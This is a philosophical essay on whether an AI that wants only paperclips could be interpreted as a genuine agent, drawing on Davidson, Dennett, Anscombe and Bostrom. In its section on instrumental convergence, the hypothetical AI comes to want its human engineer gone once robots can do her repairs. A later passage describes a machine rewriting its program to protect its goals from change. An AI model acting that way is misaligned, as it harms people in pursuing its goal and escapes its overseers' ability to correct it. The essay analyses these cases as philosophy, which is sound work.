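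The shared-value premise could therefore be read in at least four ways. It could require an agent to share our formal norms, such as consistency and means-ends reasoning in Davidson's principle of coherence; our instrumental goals, such as having tools that work; some of our substantive values (views about which particular things are worth having or doing), at least where these are basic; or our moral values. Davidson's arguments are strongest for formal norms, and the paperclip AI has those. It lacks moral values, but interpretation probably doesn't require them. It is harder to say whether interpretation requires any instrumental goals or substantive values that the AI lacks.

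### Formal norms

Suppose a speaker often joins two sentences with a word that the interpreter doesn't know, and he accepts the joined sentence when, and only when, he accepts both parts. Davidson says that the interpreter can do no better than translate the word as "and". Under that translation, the speaker correctly infers each part from the whole. The interpreter relied on this to translate the word, so she didn't discover it about him. Davidson concludes that the more basic a norm is to making sense of an agent, the less sense it makes to say that we disagree with the agent about it.

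Preferences work similarly. If someone seems to prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, we usually suppose that he changed his mind or was choosing among more than three things (perhaps iced water in one case and warm water in the other). Lillehammer picks out two further formal norms that Davidson thinks every rational creature is committed to. One is to base beliefs on all the evidence one has. The other, the principle of continence, is to do what one judges best in light of all one's relevant reasons. A man who judges that he ought to go to bed but watches another episode breaks this principle. Davidson can allow for such lapses as long as they are exceptions.

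The paperclip AI meets these formal norms at least as well as a person does, since it never acts against its own judgment. If interpretation requires only formal norms, the shared-value premise may well be true, but it gives us no reason to doubt that the AI wants only paperclips.

### Moral values

Some of what Davidson writes suggests that agents must share moral values as well. He says that our descriptive judgements are true or false because the same properties tend to cause the same beliefs in different observers, and that the same holds for moral values. He expects people who have the non-evaluative facts straight, and who fully understand one another, to agree on their basic values. (He also concludes that values are objective, a further claim that the argument against the paperclip AI doesn't need.)

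*Language and the Objectivity of Value* (2004), a University of Kansas dissertation, states the moral version explicitly. It defends a "shared-value thesis", that all thinking creatures share certain basic values, and then argues that these include ethical values. The second step adapts the philosopher Tyler Burge's argument that rational creatures have a concept of agency which lets them exercise responsibility over some of their own attitudes. However, responsibility for one's own attitudes doesn't obviously involve any concern for others. The paperclip AI could check its beliefs for errors, drop the ones it can't support and treat the mistakes as its own, all to make more paperclips.

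One of Davidson's examples counts against the moral version. A woman owns a house that two people want to buy, and she judges that one wants it more than the other. Davidson argues that she already has a basis for this comparison, because she had to rely on her own values to work out what each buyer wanted. But he separates the comparison from any decision about who ought to get the house. He says fairness, justice and social welfare "play no favored role" when we attribute desires to other people. The owner can know how badly each buyer wants the house without knowing whether either would think it unfair to outbid the other.

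In *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, Ludwig (2020) imagines a more extreme case, in which a group of sociopaths retires to an island and runs a society on sociopathic principles. Their children are sociopaths too, and over the generations the islanders lose most of our moral vocabulary. Ludwig thinks visitors could interpret the islanders without great difficulty, even though the two groups would share normative beliefs only about prudence and good reasoning.

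This seems right, and it is enough to reject the premise in its moral form. Like the paperclip AI, the islanders have no moral values, yet they clearly have beliefs and desires. But the example doesn't show that an interpreter can do without any shared substantive values. The islanders presumably like comfort and dislike pain for their own sake, just as the visitors do. The paperclip AI doesn't share even these values with us.

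### Basic values that are not moral

According to Davidson, a traveller can't learn a language without finding common ground with its speakers, in values as well as beliefs. So by the time she understands them, it is no longer an open question whether they share any of her values. Davidson even says that a creature we couldn't in principle understand in terms of our own beliefs and values would not have what we mean by thoughts.

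Davidson describes two pressures that shape an interpretation of someone's desires, one toward consistency and the other toward agreement. Other evidence often overrides the pressure toward agreement, and he allows that preferences may tolerate larger deviations than beliefs do. He doesn't say exactly how large. He thinks the limits are vague and concern the amount and kind of deviation that we can understand and explain. Disagreement about general principles is usually harder to understand than disagreement about a particular act. For example, we can easily understand a patient who refuses an anaesthetic once, but it is much harder to understand someone who never sees any point in avoiding pain.

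Davidson also writes that each person's central values include norms of consistency and of what is "valuable in itself." This remark probably supports the argument against the paperclip AI more than any of his others, because it suggests that the common ground includes some final goals.

Lillehammer thinks Davidson's argument establishes much less. He points out that "basic" values could be the values from which others derive, general rather than particular values, a large share of someone's values, or core rather than peripheral values. He settles on core values because this reading best fits Davidson's picture of attitudes as a network in which some matter more to interpretation than others. But the values he can show to be core are largely formal, such as consistency and coherence. The argument doesn't show that there is a fixed set of particular things every agent has to value.

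Davidson also argues for wider agreement without relying on charity. Two people genuinely disagree about whether an act is just only if they share criteria for justice, since otherwise they are talking about different things. If they do share the criteria, it seems that only ignorance or confusion could explain their disagreement. Lillehammer replies that the criteria often contain further evaluations. For instance, whether it is right to pay a man a compliment may depend on whether it will do him good, and people who know all the non-evaluative facts about him may still disagree about that. Competent speakers also dispute the criteria themselves. Communists, liberals and the Taliban can all be said to believe in justice. The philosopher Pascal Engel, writing in Argumenta's *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* (2017), sides with Lillehammer and adds that it would be circular to assume shared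 criteria in order to show that our values converge.

Davidson's analogy between desire and belief also has a problem. The linguist could work out what "Gavagai!" meant because beliefs are supposed to match the world and so tend to vary with what they are about. Ludwig points out that desires don't vary with their objects in this way. A farmer wants rain most when there isn't any. The interpreter therefore has to work out his desires by asking what he would have to want for his behaviour to make sense given his beliefs. This method gives her no reason to expect him to want what she wants.

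Myers has tried to rescue the analogy. In 2004 he asked whether Davidson's argument against scepticism about external things could be a model for an argument against scepticism about values. In a later book with Claudine Verheggen, which Ludwig discusses, he starts from normative beliefs, meaning beliefs about what reasons there are to act. Since these are beliefs, he thinks Davidson's argument for shared and mostly true beliefs should apply to them. He then argues that a person's desires, taken as a whole, depend on their normative beliefs.

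Myers gives the example of somebody who wants to win at chess but has no inclination at all to win by unnerving his opponent. Myers says the player wants to win because he believes it is good to develop the skills that winning requires, and unnerving people doesn't develop them. The player's desire responds to what he thinks is worth doing, so it is more than a disposition to do whatever makes winning more likely.

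If Myers is right, the paperclip AI would need normative beliefs, most of which the interpreter would have to consider true. For instance, it would probably have to believe that another creature's pain is a reason to help. Since its desires as a whole would depend on such beliefs, it would then want to help at least some of the time, so it couldn't want only paperclips.

Ludwig's first reply is that ordinary decision theory already explains the chess player. Suppose the player values a win at 2 and the growth of his skills at 10. Playing fairly gives him a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 90 per cent chance of improving, for an expected value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Unnerving his opponent gives him a 90 per cent chance of winning but only a 10 per cent chance of improving, for an expected value of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. He plays fairly because he wants to improve more than he wants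 to win. We don't need to add that his desires respond to an independent belief about what is good.

Ludwig's other reply grants that agents have normative beliefs but denies that most of these have to match ours. We judge that sticking pins in people is wrong because it harms them and we hold a principle against causing harm. We respond to the pin and the harm in the world, and the wrongness comes from the principle. An interpreter could recognize the concept of wrongness in an agent with quite different principles by how the concept guides the agent's actions. If a machine applied a word to melting down paperclips, and avoided doing whatever it applied the word to, the interpreter could reasonably translate the word as "wrong".

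Paul Hurley offers a third view of desire in *Davidson's Debt to Anscombe* (2020). He argues that Davidson follows Elizabeth Anscombe in holding that each individual desire includes a judgement that its object is good or desirable. On this reading, the AI judges that more paperclips would be good. An interpreter can attribute this judgement to the AI while thinking it false, just as she can attribute a false belief. This leaves the question of how many such judgements she can reject before she has to give up the interpretation.

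Lewis calls the Davidsonian view "too good to be true", and the description fits Myers's version especially well. If Myers were right, no agent with desires could be wrong about most of what is worth wanting. Lewis's remark isn't an argument, but the burden of proof does seem to be on anyone who thinks that having desires guarantees this.

### Ten things that the AI and an engineer both want

Whether the paperclip AI shares enough of our values may depend on how we count them. Suppose the AI runs the machines in a paperclip factory and works alongside a human engineer. The two share at least ten preferences, though often for different reasons.

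| What both prefer | The engineer's reason | The AI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that work | She can finish the job and go home | Broken tools make no paperclips |
| Accurate maps | Her deliveries arrive | It can find more ore |
| Spare energy | A power cut would ruin her week | A power cut would stop the presses |
| Not being destroyed | She enjoys her life | Nobody else would make as many paperclips |
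| A steady supply of steel | Her customers are waiting | Steel becomes paperclips |
| Early warning of faults | Faulty machines injure people | Faulty machines make fewer paperclips |
| Less wasted wire | Wire costs money | Each scrap could have been a paperclip |
| Knowing how metals behave | She is curious, and it helps her designs | It can bend wire faster |
| Suppliers who keep their word | She hates being let down | It can plan production |
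| Time to test a plan first | She would be ashamed of a costly mistake | A bad plan loses paperclips |

The AI wants more paperclips for their own sake, but the engineer wants more only while people are buying them.

The two agree on ten evaluations out of eleven, or about 91 per cent, but this figure means very little. It would rise if we listed drills, presses and wire-cutters separately instead of grouping them as tools, and fall if we added the engineer's daughter, her friends and her piano, which matter to the AI only as they affect the supply of paperclips. There is no obvious way to count somebody's values, so a premise that required agreement on most of them would have no clear meaning. Lillehammer also sets the purely quantitative reading aside, because it takes little account of how important the different values are.

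His own reading, on which centrality is what matters, is more promising, but a value can be central in two ways. Paperclips are central to the AI because without that goal it would have no reason to want any of the ten things in the table. For Davidson, however, a norm is central if we need it to make sense of an agent at all. Wanting paperclips for their own sake isn't central in this way, because we can make sense of the engineer without it. We can also make some sense of the AI before we know its ultimate goal. An interpreter who sees it replace a worn blade can tell that it wants the blade sharp without knowing why. To tell this, she has to assume that it usually takes steps toward what it wants.

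If we count only what each of them wants for its own sake, the AI and the engineer agree on nothing. Even survival doesn't count, since the AI wants to survive only as a means. Of the three ways of counting, only this one clearly excludes the AI. It has some textual support in Davidson's remark about what is valuable in itself, and Lewis's principle of charity also refers to basic intrinsic values. But Lillehammer notes that sharply dividing foundational from derived values fits poorly with Davidson's holism, which holds that attitudes get their content from their relations to one another.

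Final goals also have no special status in the decision theory that Davidson's interpreter uses. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of a sentence's being true is the average of the values of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose that a paperclip is worth 1 to the AI. It thinks that if a certain press works, there is an 80 per cent chance of 100 extra paperclips and a 20 per cent chance of none. Counting from a situation with no extra paperclips, the value of the press's working is

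$$0.8 \times 100 + 0.2 \times 0 = 80.$$

An AI that values a working press only for making paperclips might value it at 80. An agent that loves working presses for their own sake, and cares nothing for paperclips, might also value it at 80. To tell the two agents apart, the interpreter has to see how their valuations change when their beliefs change. If both learn that the press is the wrong size for paperclip wire, its value falls to 0 for the AI but stays at 80 for the agent that loves presses.

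An interpreter therefore has to understand quite a lot about an agent before she can say which of its desires are final, and she can reach that understanding without assuming that she shares any of its final goals. A defender of the argument against the paperclip AI could reply that charity applies to the finished interpretation, and that some final goals must match once the interpreter has identified which ones are final. But Davidson's reason for matching values was that it lets the interpreter identify what the agent's desires are about, and she can do that without wanting the same things for their own sake.

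### Instrumental convergence as common ground

Someone who accepts Davidson's view of interpretation could try to accommodate the paperclip AI by appealing to Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence and arguing that shared means, such as those in the table, are the common ground Davidson requires. The interpreter watches the AI sharpen blades, recharge batteries and move its steel away from a flood. She would do the same in its place, so she can use her own preferences to work out its beliefs, such as that there was steel at the depot it went to. Later she notices that it never sells a paperclip unless the money will buy more wire, which her own preferences don't explain. By then she understands enough of its other desires to see that the desire behind this is different from hers.

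The proposal fits an argument in Davidson's "The Interpersonal Comparison of Values". An interpreter uses her own sentences to describe another person's attitudes, and these sentences are identified by the part they play in her own thoughts, feelings and behaviour. A sentence she uses to describe someone else's attitude must play an appropriately similar part for that person. "There is a fire in the workshop" meets this condition easily. The engineer and the AI would both infer that the tools are in danger, want the sentence to be false, and look for an extinguisher. The comparison holds even though the AI is worried only about paperclips.

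The AI does less well with "The engineer is in pain". It would infer this from the same evidence as anyone else, such as a cry or a crushed finger, and make the same predictions about how slowly she will work. But the sentence wouldn't move it as it moves most people. By Davidson's standard this is a failure of fit, and there would be many others, such as those concerning friendship, music and grief. But fit is a matter of degree, and the standard requires only enough similarity to make the differences intelligible. The AI's indifference to pain is quite easy to understand once one knows that it cares about output.

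An obvious objection is that the AI wants what the engineer wants only as long as this leads to paperclips. Suppose the factory makes 1,000 paperclips a day while she maintains the machines and would make only 600 without her. Her presence is then worth 400 paperclips a day to the AI, and it protects her as carefully as a friend would. Then it builds robots that can do her repairs, so the factory would make 1,000 a day without her, and another press in the space her desk takes up could make 50 more. Her presence is now worth −50 a day, and the AI wants her gone, although its final goal hasn't changed.

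The objection is even stronger when the engineer and the AI want the same things for themselves. Lillehammer distinguishes two ways desires can converge. Harry and Andy might each want pickled eels for himself, or both might want Harry to have them. The engineer and the AI each want spare energy for their own projects, so if there isn't enough for both, this makes them rivals. Many of the values in the table are of this kind, which should worry anyone who hoped that shared values would make the AI friendly.

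Interpretation requires enough overlap between the AI's reasons and ours to explain what it does at the time, but not friendliness or lasting agreement. While the AI protects the engineer, the interpreter can explain this by her usefulness. When it stops, the interpreter can explain that by the robots and the space her desk takes up. The change improves the interpretation, because it shows that the AI valued the engineer only as a means. The same is true between people. Allies in a war may have nothing in common except an enemy, and they may turn on each other when the enemy surrenders. We don't conclude that they never understood each other, or that one of them had no goals.

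Much of the agreement in values also remains after the circumstances change. Once the AI has gotten rid of the engineer, it still prefers sharp blades to blunt ones and accurate maps to inaccurate ones. An interpreter watching from a distance would have almost as much evidence as before.

A better objection is that instrumental convergence doesn't cover every possible goal. A machine whose only final goal is to melt itself down as soon as possible would have no use for a long life, a steady supply of steel or reliable suppliers. If interpretation depended on shared instrumental goals, this machine should be much harder to interpret than the paperclip AI. Yet an observer would have a fairly good idea of what it wanted after watching it open the workshop door, avoid a wet patch on the floor, charge its battery just enough to cross the yard, and climb into the furnace.

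The interpreter shares a set of conditional judgements with both machines. For example, they all judge that a charged battery is worth having if one has to cross the yard, whatever one wants to do on the other side. They agree because they have mostly true beliefs about yards and batteries and take the means to their ends. We should therefore expect shared instrumental goals when an agent that meets the requirements of formal norms and true beliefs pursues almost any goal in the same world as ours, so sharing them is not really a further requirement. The conditional judgements would still be shared after the repair robots arrive, since the AI and the engineer would still agree that a repairer is worth protecting if nothing else can do the repairs. A critic may object that this isn't yet agreement in *values*, but if he means that the AI must also share some of our final goals, he needs an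 argument that doesn't depend on how we work out what it is doing.

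## Whether single strange goals can be understood

A critic who thinks the paperclip AI must share some of our final goals could argue that some things make no sense as final goals. Wanting a saucer of mud for its own sake, for example, seems to make no sense no matter how much an interpreter learns about the rest of the agent's life. Wanting only paperclips might make no sense either, even if the interpreter could follow every step of the AI's planning.

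### Seeing some good in what one wants

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud but doesn't want it for anything. Anscombe thinks we would try to find out what he sees in it. Perhaps he enjoys squeezing mud between his fingers, or this mud comes from the village where he grew up. An answer like this presents the mud as desirable in some respect, and she calls it a desirability characterisation. Once he has given one, asking "What for?" no longer makes sense. If he has none to give, she thinks we don't understand him when he says he wants the mud. She uses the example to show that people can't want just anything they can describe.

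A desirability characterisation can be monstrous. Anscombe's examples include the thought that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. This thought ends the series of "What for?" questions, but the Nazi's reasoning can still be criticised. The thing a person wants doesn't have to be good either, but Anscombe adds, in a passage that Bond quotes in *On Desiring the Desirable* (1981), that the good the person sees in it "must really be one of the many forms of good". For example, someone may wrongly think that mud baths are healthy, but health has to be a real form of good.

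The paperclip AI has trouble meeting this condition. It must find paperclips good in some recognizable way, such as pleasant, useful or fitting, and not just judge that more of them would be good. This condition may not be very strict, since if "it befits a Nazi" is an acceptable answer, perhaps "it befits a paperclip maker" is too. Anscombe could reply that the Nazi has a perverted idea of loyalty, which is a form of good in other settings, and that the AI has nothing similar. But she would then need a list of the real forms of good, and a reason to think the list holds for every possible agent and not only for humans.

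The philosopher Warren Quinn used a different example in "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993). His Radio Man is in a state that causes him to turn on any radio within reach. He isn't hoping to hear music or the news. He doesn't even care whether the radio picks up a station, as Lenman explains in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah* (2005). Quinn was attacking the view that desires and similar attitudes, which can't be true or false, are central to moral thought. If a desire were only a state that moves a person to act, Radio Man would have one, and it ought to give him some reason to turn on radios. Quinn thinks it gives him none, because Radio Man sees nothing good in turning them on.

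Both examples rest on a view that philosophers call the guise of the good. Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, describes it as a family of views on which people act, or feel moved to act, because of some good they see in what they do. "Good" here covers much more than moral value. The philosopher Gregory compares the usual version with one on which people desire to do only what they believe they have reason to do. As a view about desire, the guise of the good implies that a bare disposition to bring something about is not a desire, and so that Radio Man doesn't want to turn on radios even though he is disposed to do it.

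Boswell points out that Anscombe and Quinn mean different things by intelligibility. Anscombe asks whether other people can make sense of someone as wanting a thing, while Quinn asks whether an action makes sense to the person doing it. Boswell gives a real example of an action that fails Quinn's test. A man named Dave was walking down a quiet street one night when it occurred to him that he should kneel in front of an approaching car. It seemed to make perfect sense, so he did it. The car stopped in time, but when the driver demanded to know what he was doing, Dave had no idea, and he still had no idea about 25 years later.

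The paperclip AI isn't much like Dave or Radio Man, because it knows why it does most things. It moves the steel to keep the presses running, and it keeps the presses running to make paperclips. Only the question of why it wants to make paperclips has no answer. Quinn's example therefore has little bearing on most of what the AI does. Anscombe's example is more of a threat, because it concerns whether anyone can attribute the final goal to the AI at all.

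### Wanting as a disposition

Lenman thinks that the man who wants a saucer of mud seems unintelligible largely because he hasn't said clearly what he wants. Someone who says "I want a fish" in a restaurant wants to eat one, and someone who says it on a riverbank, holding a rod, wants to catch one. We can tell because we know what people usually do with fish. We don't know what people usually do with saucers of mud, so we have to guess. But if the man says he wants somebody to bring him a saucer of mud and put it in his hands, we know exactly what he wants, and this is why we find him odd.

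Failing to understand what someone wants is therefore different from failing to see why anyone would want it. A passenger who asks for the most uncomfortable seat on the plane baffles us, but we know which seat to give him. Lenman takes Anscombe to mean that the man with the mud is talking literal nonsense, and he can cite her remark that to say "I merely want this" is to "deprive the word of sense". She may have meant something weaker. Elsewhere in *Intention*, she discusses people who say they did something for no particular reason. When we say that this answer makes no sense, she explains, we mean that we can't understand the speaker, not that the language excludes the words. On either reading, a desire can baffle us only if we have some idea of what it is a desire for, and the AI's goal, that there be as many paperclips as possible, is easy to state.

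In "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987), the philosopher Michael Smith gives a rival account of desire, on which to want something is to be in a state that disposes one to do whatever one believes will bring it about. The person need not see anything good in what they want. Smith compares what happens to a belief and to a desire when the world doesn't match them. If a woman believes her kettle is full and then sees that it is empty, the belief tends to disappear. If she wants the kettle to be full, the desire tends to stay and to dispose her to fill it.

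All four strange characters have desires in this sense. The first man wants his saucer of mud if he would walk to the river once he believed there was mud there. Parfit's hedonist tries to avoid pain on most days and to move it to Tuesdays when he can. Bostrom's sand counter does whatever it believes will let it count more sand. Radio Man qualifies too, if his behaviour depends on his beliefs. If he knows there is a radio in a locked cupboard, he should look for the key, and if he learns that the radio on the shelf is a painted box, he should leave it alone. If his hand merely jerks toward anything with a dial, that is a reflex, which is not a desire on Smith's account.

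The British philosopher Bernard Williams also rejected the guise of the good. As Orsi explains in *Bernard Williams on the Guise of the Good*, Williams thought it takes an "extra step" to get from wanting something to thinking of it as good. Orsi considers two types of answer to Williams and rejects both.

Quinn may still be right that a bare disposition gives nobody a reason to act. But the argument against the paperclip AI depends on the stronger claim that such a disposition isn't a goal, which is hard to believe when the disposition explains years of careful planning. Someone could reserve the word "desire" for states that involve seeing some good in what is desired. The AI would then have a different state that played the same role in its planning, and an interpreter would still have to identify that state to explain what the AI does.

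### Pain on future Tuesdays

Parfit's hedonist, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, is much closer to an ordinary person. In the passage that Bostrom quotes, Parfit stipulates that on each Tuesday the man cares in the normal way about what happens to him, and that the indifference is a bare fact. Parfit uses the example to argue that being rational takes more than acting on consistent beliefs and preferences, since the hedonist does this and Parfit thinks he is plainly irrational.

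He is nonetheless easy to interpret. Suppose he would normally pay £10 to avoid each unit of pain, and he has to choose between an operation on Tuesday that involves nine units and one on Wednesday that involves one. On Monday, he counts the Tuesday operation as costing nothing and the Wednesday operation as costing £10, so he books Tuesday. Just after midnight, the cost of the Tuesday operation rises to £90, and he tries to switch to Wednesday. An interpreter who knows about the exception can predict both the booking and the attempt to change it. (Lewis's preference for natural desires counts against the exception only until there is good evidence for it, and here there is plenty.)

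The philosopher Sharon Street, in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009), argues that the hedonist isn't obviously irrational either, once we imagine him in enough detail. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) sets out her argument and rejects it. Street distinguishes two versions of the hedonist. In one, his preferences change at midnight, as in the example of the operations. His earlier self plots against his Tuesday self, which then tries to undo the plot, almost as if a new agent took over his body once a week.

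Street's other hedonist, Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays, perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history. He still feels the pain, but he is as detached from it as a Buddhist monk might be from the heat of hot coals. Since he doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, it is sensible for him to schedule his operations for Tuesdays. Indy is coherent and fairly easy to sympathize with, but he doesn't fit Parfit's description, because he doesn't care in the normal way about what is happening to him on a Tuesday.

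*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* argues that Indy isn't really responding to what day it is. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice one morning that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. The post therefore imagines him choosing between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience. In the first, he suffers intensely on Tuesday, after the operators have brainwashed him into thinking it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from the pain. In the second, he suffers moderately on Wednesday. Choosing the Wednesday session would show that he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, while choosing the Tuesday session would make him look as irrational as Parfit thought.

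This seems a good objection to Street's claim about rationality, but it doesn't make the hedonist any harder to understand. Anyone who follows the example immediately understands why a truly Tuesday-indifferent man will choose the intense suffering.

Street's way of making strange agents understandable may not work for the paperclip AI, however. Indy makes sense to us because he turns out to want to avoid suffering, which is a familiar desire. More detail about the AI might not reveal anything familiar. If we learned that engineers built it to run a factory and gave it credit for each paperclip, we would understand how it came to want paperclips, but we wouldn't see anything good in having them, so the goal would still be alien.

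### One strange goal among many, or nothing else

Lillehammer thinks that Davidson's account is arguably consistent with desires like those of the mud collector and the Nazi, provided that the rest of the person's attitudes are basically coherent and generally respond to the world as we take it to be. He quotes Davidson's remark that attitudes are "never irrational in themselves, but only as part of a larger pattern."

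Suppose the mud collector is otherwise an ordinary man, with a job, a daughter and a dislike of cold weather. His ordinary desires give an interpreter grounds to take him seriously, when she might otherwise suspect a joke or a mistranslation. She can also compare them with his desire for mud. If he skips a good lunch to collect it but wouldn't miss his daughter's birthday for it, she knows roughly how much he wants it.

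The sand counter has none of these ordinary desires, since all it wants for its own sake is to count sand. Bostrom uses the example to show that an artificial mind could be much less human than a space alien. An alien would presumably have evolved, so it wouldn't be very surprising if it cared about food, injury or its offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for its own sake, "not even to the slightest degree". The paperclip AI resembles the sand counter in this respect, not the mud collector.

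Showing that an agent could have any one strange desire doesn't show that it could have only strange desires. Someone can be wrong about any particular fact about rabbits, but if he were wrong about all of them, we would doubt that he was thinking about rabbits. Desires may work similarly. Lillehammer's defence of strange desires is compatible with this. He says only that Davidson's argument doesn't establish a fixed set of things that everybody must value, and he leaves room for agreement about other substantive values to compensate for a strange desire. He also thinks that agents who disagreed on every evaluative claim couldn't communicate.

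The sand counter's interpreter can probably understand it even if it has no ordinary final goals, though. She has grounds to take it seriously because its planning is consistent. It builds sieves, charges its lamps before dark and marks off the stretches of beach it has finished, and she agrees that these are good ways to count sand. She doesn't need a scale, because the machine has no other final goal to weigh against this one. Lenman mentions a possible creature that only wants to keep eating plankton. He doubts that it would form the concept of a reason, but he can easily say what it wants. The sand counter makes far more complicated plans than the plankton eater, but its final goal is about as easy to state.

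A machine with many final goals, all of them alien, would be much harder to interpret. If it had two, an interpreter would have to find the rate at which it would trade one for the other. If it had fifty, she would have to find 49 independent rates and also work out what the fifty goals were. Humans may have as many goals, but she can guess most of them, and their rough order of importance, from her own case. The same guesses about this machine would mislead her. Several quite different lists of goals might fit its behaviour about equally well, and perhaps nothing would settle which was right. The tolerance that Lillehammer finds in Davidson's account can therefore extend to a machine with one simple alien goal, but it may not extend to every machine whose goals are all alien.

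### Irrational without being unintelligent

A strange goal may be easy to identify and still be irrational by some standard. Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent agent could have such a goal, because by intelligence he means only skill at planning and similar tasks. Parfit's hedonist could therefore plan faultlessly while lacking the sensitivity to "objective reason" that a fully rational agent might need. Bostrom treats morality in the same way. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent could be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. He prefers this narrower notion of intelligence because it is more relevant to working out what different kinds of systems would do.

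Bostrom's reply doesn't answer the interpretivist, whose objection applies to stupid agents as much as to intelligent ones. The reply is useful only once we have independent reasons to attribute the goal, as we do with the sand counter.

Parfit's hedonist is also a slightly awkward example of a good planner, because every Tuesday he tries to undo the plans he made on Monday. If he expected this, he might ask the hospital on Monday for a booking he couldn't change. Bostrom argues later in the paper that agents generally have an instrumental reason to keep their final goals from changing, since they are more likely to achieve a goal in the future if they still have it then. So if a machine had the hedonist's preferences and could rewrite its own program, it would have a reason on Monday to delete the concern for present pain it would otherwise have on Tuesday. It would still be irrational by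 Parfit's standard, but it would no longer try to undo its plans on Tuesday.

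## Detecting a goal without sharing it

An interpreter works out what the sand counter wants mostly by prediction. She attributes the goal of counting sand because doing so helps her predict what the machine will do next, and she would drop that attribution if the machine stopped going to the beach. This suggests a rival to Davidson's account. On the rival account, a system is an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour better than treating it any other way. The interpretation premise still holds, because a system has only the goals that the best interpretation assigns. But the best interpretation is now the one that predicts best, and it isn't obvious why that interpretation should assign values like ours.

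### The intentional stance

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its designer intended, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring. If the clock can't work as designed, for example because it has been pumped full of liquid helium, we have to return to the physical stance. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. We predict that it will act to get what it wants, given its beliefs.

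The intentional stance works on people almost all the time, and also on most mammals, on chess computers and, to a small extent, on clams. But it has to fail for some things, or everything would be an agent. Dennett gives the example of the lectern in his lecture room, which someone could treat as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. The prediction that it will stay put is correct, but the intentional stance adds no predictive power here, because we already knew the lectern wouldn't move and chose the belief and the desire to fit.

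*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter test, under which we should use concepts like belief and desire only where they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. The test is meant to exclude thermostats, to which Dennett is willing to attribute a few very thin beliefs. The paperclip AI would pass both tests. Buying steel, repairing a press and moving stock away from a flood are physically very different, but the goal of making paperclips connects them.

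The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection to this approach. Suppose Martians arrive who know enough physics to predict everything humans do, particle by particle. They don't need the intentional stance, so it may seem that humans are not believers from their point of view, and that being a believer depends on who is watching.

Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something real. They can predict the exact movements of a stockbroker's fingers on the telephone as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements, or a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market, and someone who doesn't see this has missed a pattern. Dennett also imagines a prediction contest in which a Martian and a human listen to Mrs Gardner on the telephone. Her caller is bringing the boss home to dinner, and she tells him to pick up some wine and drive carefully.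 The human predicts that within an hour a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way, and he can't understand how the human managed without those calculations.

We can therefore choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but Dennett holds that whether it would succeed is a perfectly objective matter. Some later work describes his view differently. For instance, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) takes the intentional stance to imply roughly that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, which is closer to the view Dennett was trying to discourage.

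### Patterns that more than one observer can find

Dennett (1991) explains in *Real Patterns* what makes such a pattern objective. He prints six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. The same program produced all six by alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, with varying amounts of random error. One could transmit any of the pictures by listing all 900 dots, but for a picture with few errors, it is much shorter to describe the bars and list the exceptions. On this view, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone thinks of that description.

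His larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that a computer turns on and off by a single rule. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. Under this rule, a configuration of about ten trillion cells can work as a general-purpose computer that plays chess. An observer who knows only the rule can predict the next move by calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. An observer who realizes that the configuration is playing chess and trying to win can often guess the move in her head.

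To do this, the observer needs to know the rules of chess and what counts as winning, but she doesn't need to care about the game. Likewise, "it wants paperclips" is a very short description that predicts a great deal of the paperclip AI's behaviour, and it is just as short and accurate if nobody sees the point of paperclips.

Patterns of this kind can conflict. Dennett imagines two interpreters, Brown and Jones, who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman, Ella. Both usually predict her behavior correctly, and each treats his own errors as noise. Then Brown predicts that she will kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown turns out to be right, Jones may have been right in other disagreements, and there need be no deeper fact about whose interpretation is better overall. This indeterminacy is more serious than the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius,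 to which Davidson compares it, because the two interpreters make different predictions.

Rival interpretations of this kind could also arise for the paperclip AI. One interpreter might take it to want paperclips and another to want neatly bent wire, with each getting a few predictions wrong. Such a tie wouldn't favour human values, because both goals would be alien.

### The desires a system ought to have

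Dennett's fundamental rule in *True Believers* is to attribute the desires that a system ought to have, which seems to bring value charity back. For people, this means starting with survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the absence of pain. He adds that naming one of these usually ends a series of "Why?" questions, much as a desirability characterisation does for Anscombe. Bizarre or harmful desires need "special stories", as false beliefs do.

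The comparison with false beliefs could be a problem for the paperclip AI. Dennett holds that the story behind a false belief consists mainly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the next barstool still believes, correctly, that he is sitting in a bar. If desires work exactly the same way, a bizarre desire must grow out of ordinary ones, but the AI has no ordinary final goals.

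But "ought" here is relative to the system's place in the world and its purpose. A chess computer ought to want to win, and nobody thinks it should also want food and comfort. By the same standard, a machine built to make paperclips ought to want paperclips. The list of basic desires works for people because, as Dennett explains, evolution designed them to want what they ought to want. That explanation doesn't apply to a machine that didn't evolve.

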